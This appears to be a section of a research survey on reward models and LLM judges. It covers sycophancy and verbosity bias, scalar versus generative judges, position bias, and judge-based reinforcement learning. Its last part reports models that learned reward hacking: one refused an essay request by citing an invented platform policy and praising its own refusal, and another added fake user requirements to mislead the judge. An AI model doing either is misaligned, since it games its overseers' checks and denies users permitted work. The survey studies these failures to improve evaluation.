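A grader can also learn to use agreement with the user as a shortcut, a bias researchers call sycophancy. If users who state an opinion are usually right, answers that agree with them are usually better. Raters may also enjoy agreement for its own sake. Either way, the grader learns to score agreeing answers higher, even when they repeat the user's mistake. A controlled test would keep both answers fixed, change only the opinion in the prompt, and measure how much the gap between their scores changes. Human votes alone can't expose the bias, because a flattering answer that wins the vote counts as the correct choice.

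PPE gives a rough measure of how much a preference for longer answers helps or hurts a grader. Its baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, prefers longer answers, matched 59.8% of votes on hard prompts. That is a higher share than five of the reward models matched, including one with 340 billion parameters. On the half of the benchmark made up of checkable problems, the baseline picked the right answer only 46% of the time, and on code only 31%.

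In *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test of how easily wordiness and formatting mislead graders. They used pairs of answers to maths problems, in which the preferred answer was correct and the other wrong. They rewrote a chosen share of the training pairs to make the correct answer wordier, but made the wrong answer wordier in the test pairs. A second version did the same with formal and informal formatting. A scalar grader was more easily misled than Con-J, a generative judge that writes out reasons with its verdict.

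After every training pair was rewritten to favor wordiness, both kinds of model got over 99% of the training pairs right. On ordinary test pairs where the shorter answer was correct, Con-J was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for a version that gave no reasons. Writing reasons therefore reduced the bias, but much of it remained. In the formatting test, Con-J's advantage over the scalar grader came mostly on pairs that the untrained language model already judged well. Con-J seems to have been less biased partly because it kept the untrained model's judgments, which would be a drawback if developers wanted to teach it a different standard.

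### What corrections cost

In the worked example above, removing length from the grader loses 5 points on the original kind of pairs and gains 15 on the new kind. A real correction can lose more if raters actually prefer longer answers, because the grader then no longer reflects part of their preference.

The PPE results include a grader called OffsetBias, which its developers trained on data designed to reduce such biases. It matched only 59.1% of votes on hard prompts, compared with 64.6% for Athene-RM-8B, another grader of the same size. The two graders differ in more than their treatment of bias, so the 5.5-point difference is only a rough estimate of how much agreement is lost by reducing bias. On code, OffsetBias picked the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 62% for Athene and 68% for the next-best grader in the table. Despite its lower agreement with individual votes, human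 voters still preferred the model trained with OffsetBias to the original Llama model, by 1,200 to 1,178.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* proposes a more general correction, which penalises the grader if its internal representations move too far from the pretrained model's. The penalty improved transfer to other datasets and kept accuracy competitive on the original one. It should help most when the pretrained model's features are better than those the grader would learn from the labels.

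### Generative judges trained on the same preferences

In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues trained scalar graders and generative judges from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To train the best judge, they had the model write reasons and a verdict several times for each pair, then used DPO to make reasoning that led to the right verdict more likely than reasoning that led to the wrong one. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback, which has general prompts with labels from a language model, and UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic.

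Ye and colleagues used a similar method for Con-J, but with 220,000 human-labelled pairs. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with two base models and two sets of human preferences.

| Study | Training data | Test | Scalar grader | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahan and colleagues | UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 73–74 | 73.9 |
| Mahan and colleagues | UltraInteract | Held-out pairs | about 94 | 90.2 |
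| Mahan and colleagues | UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | below 50 | 87.2 |
| Ye and colleagues | Creative writing | Held-out pairs | 69.4 | 72.4 |
| Ye and colleagues | Maths | Held-out pairs | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Ye and colleagues | Code | Held-out pairs | 69.4 | 70.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Anthropic comparisons | RewardBench | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2 preferences | RewardBench | 83.9 | 84.1 |
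| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | Anthropic comparisons | RewardBench | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B | HelpSteer2 preferences | RewardBench | 77.3 | 85.3 |

The two designs scored similarly on familiar material. The scalar grader was ahead on UltraInteract, and the generative judge, Con-J, was clearly ahead only on creative writing. On RewardBench, Con-J always did better, by margins ranging from 0.2 to more than 37 points.

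The generative judge had much of its strength on new material before training. When the untrained Llama model gave reasons and took a majority vote over 32 attempts, it scored 77.8 on RewardBench. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 81.9. Voting added about 3.8 points to the trained judge's score. Without it, the judge would have done no better than one that Mahan and colleagues trained to name the winner without giving reasons, which scored 78.9. A scalar grader can draw on less of this earlier ability because its new output layer starts from random weights.

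The kind of reasoning a judge is trained on also matters. Mahan and colleagues trained another judge to imitate explanations that a model had written after seeing the correct verdict. This judge did as well as the best judge on familiar pairs but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench.

Huang and colleagues' results should also be read with caution. They reported the better of two training methods for their generative judge, and that judge had first learned from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The scalar grader's results depended heavily on its base model. After training on HelpSteer2 preferences, the Llama version scored 91.8 on reasoning questions, 14 points above the generative judge, while the Qwen version scored 61.4.

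A judge's written reasons don't always reliably explain why an answer is better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with critiques by people. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct verdicts, and a 7-billion-parameter judge did so for 44%. A guess between two verdicts is right half the time, so training that rewards only the verdict also rewards bad reasoning. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may have made a valid point that the human hadn't mentioned. But rewarding critiques that matched the human ones made verdicts more accurate, which suggests that many of the flaws were real.

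### The order of the answers

A judge that reads both answers together, unlike a scalar grader, can favour whichever comes first. If $\Delta$ is the judge's real preference for answer A and $b$ is its bias towards the first position, the log-odds of choosing A are $\Delta+b$ when A comes first and $\Delta-b$ when it comes second. With $\Delta=0.3$ and $b=0.5$, the judge picks whichever answer comes first. Averaging the two log-odds cancels $b$ but requires running the judge twice.

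Several benchmarks now give credit only if the judge picks the right answer when the two answers are shown in both orders, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. A judge that always picks the first answer would get 50% on an ordinary test and zero under this rule. On JudgeBench, which uses this rule, Xu and colleagues report 84.9% for GPT-5 and 64.3% for their own 20-billion-parameter judge.

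### Training models with judges when nothing can be checked

All the comparisons between the two designs so far measured accuracy on fixed pairs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judges to train other models on open-ended tasks. Their gold model was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, which rated answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on these ratings, used each judge to provide the reward for reinforcement learning, and had gpt-oss-120b rate the trained models' answers to new prompts. Some judges gave a rating immediately, while others reasoned first, having learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

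| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Trained model's rating from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with marking criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without gpt-oss-120b's examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
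| 8 billion, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100. It didn't predict the outcome, since the judge with the highest agreement failed and the one with the lowest succeeded. Using larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Judges that reasoned longer gave better results, but the most successful wrote about 980 tokens per verdict, so training this way takes a lot of compute.

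The apparent success was misleading. The ratings rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, so the researchers read the models' outputs. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays. It then added a marker to suggest that its reply was over, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found the same strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they checked.

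The trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b after the researchers rewrote the judging instructions several times to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The Llama model beat the benchmark's reference answers about 90% of the time in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5, but only 39% of the time on hard prompts.

Judges that compare two answers were no harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues trained a reasoning judge that matched gpt-oss-120b's choices 94.8% of the time, then used it to train the same Llama model. This training took about six times as long. The Llama model learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 often treated these as the user's words and marked the other answer down. The Llama model scored 91% in creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's much stronger o3.

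In the earlier gold-model experiments, a falling gold score revealed over-optimisation. Here the gold model could be fooled by the same tricks as the judges that had learned from it, so its score rose as the answers got worse. Stronger judges changed which tricks worked, but the model being trained still found one.
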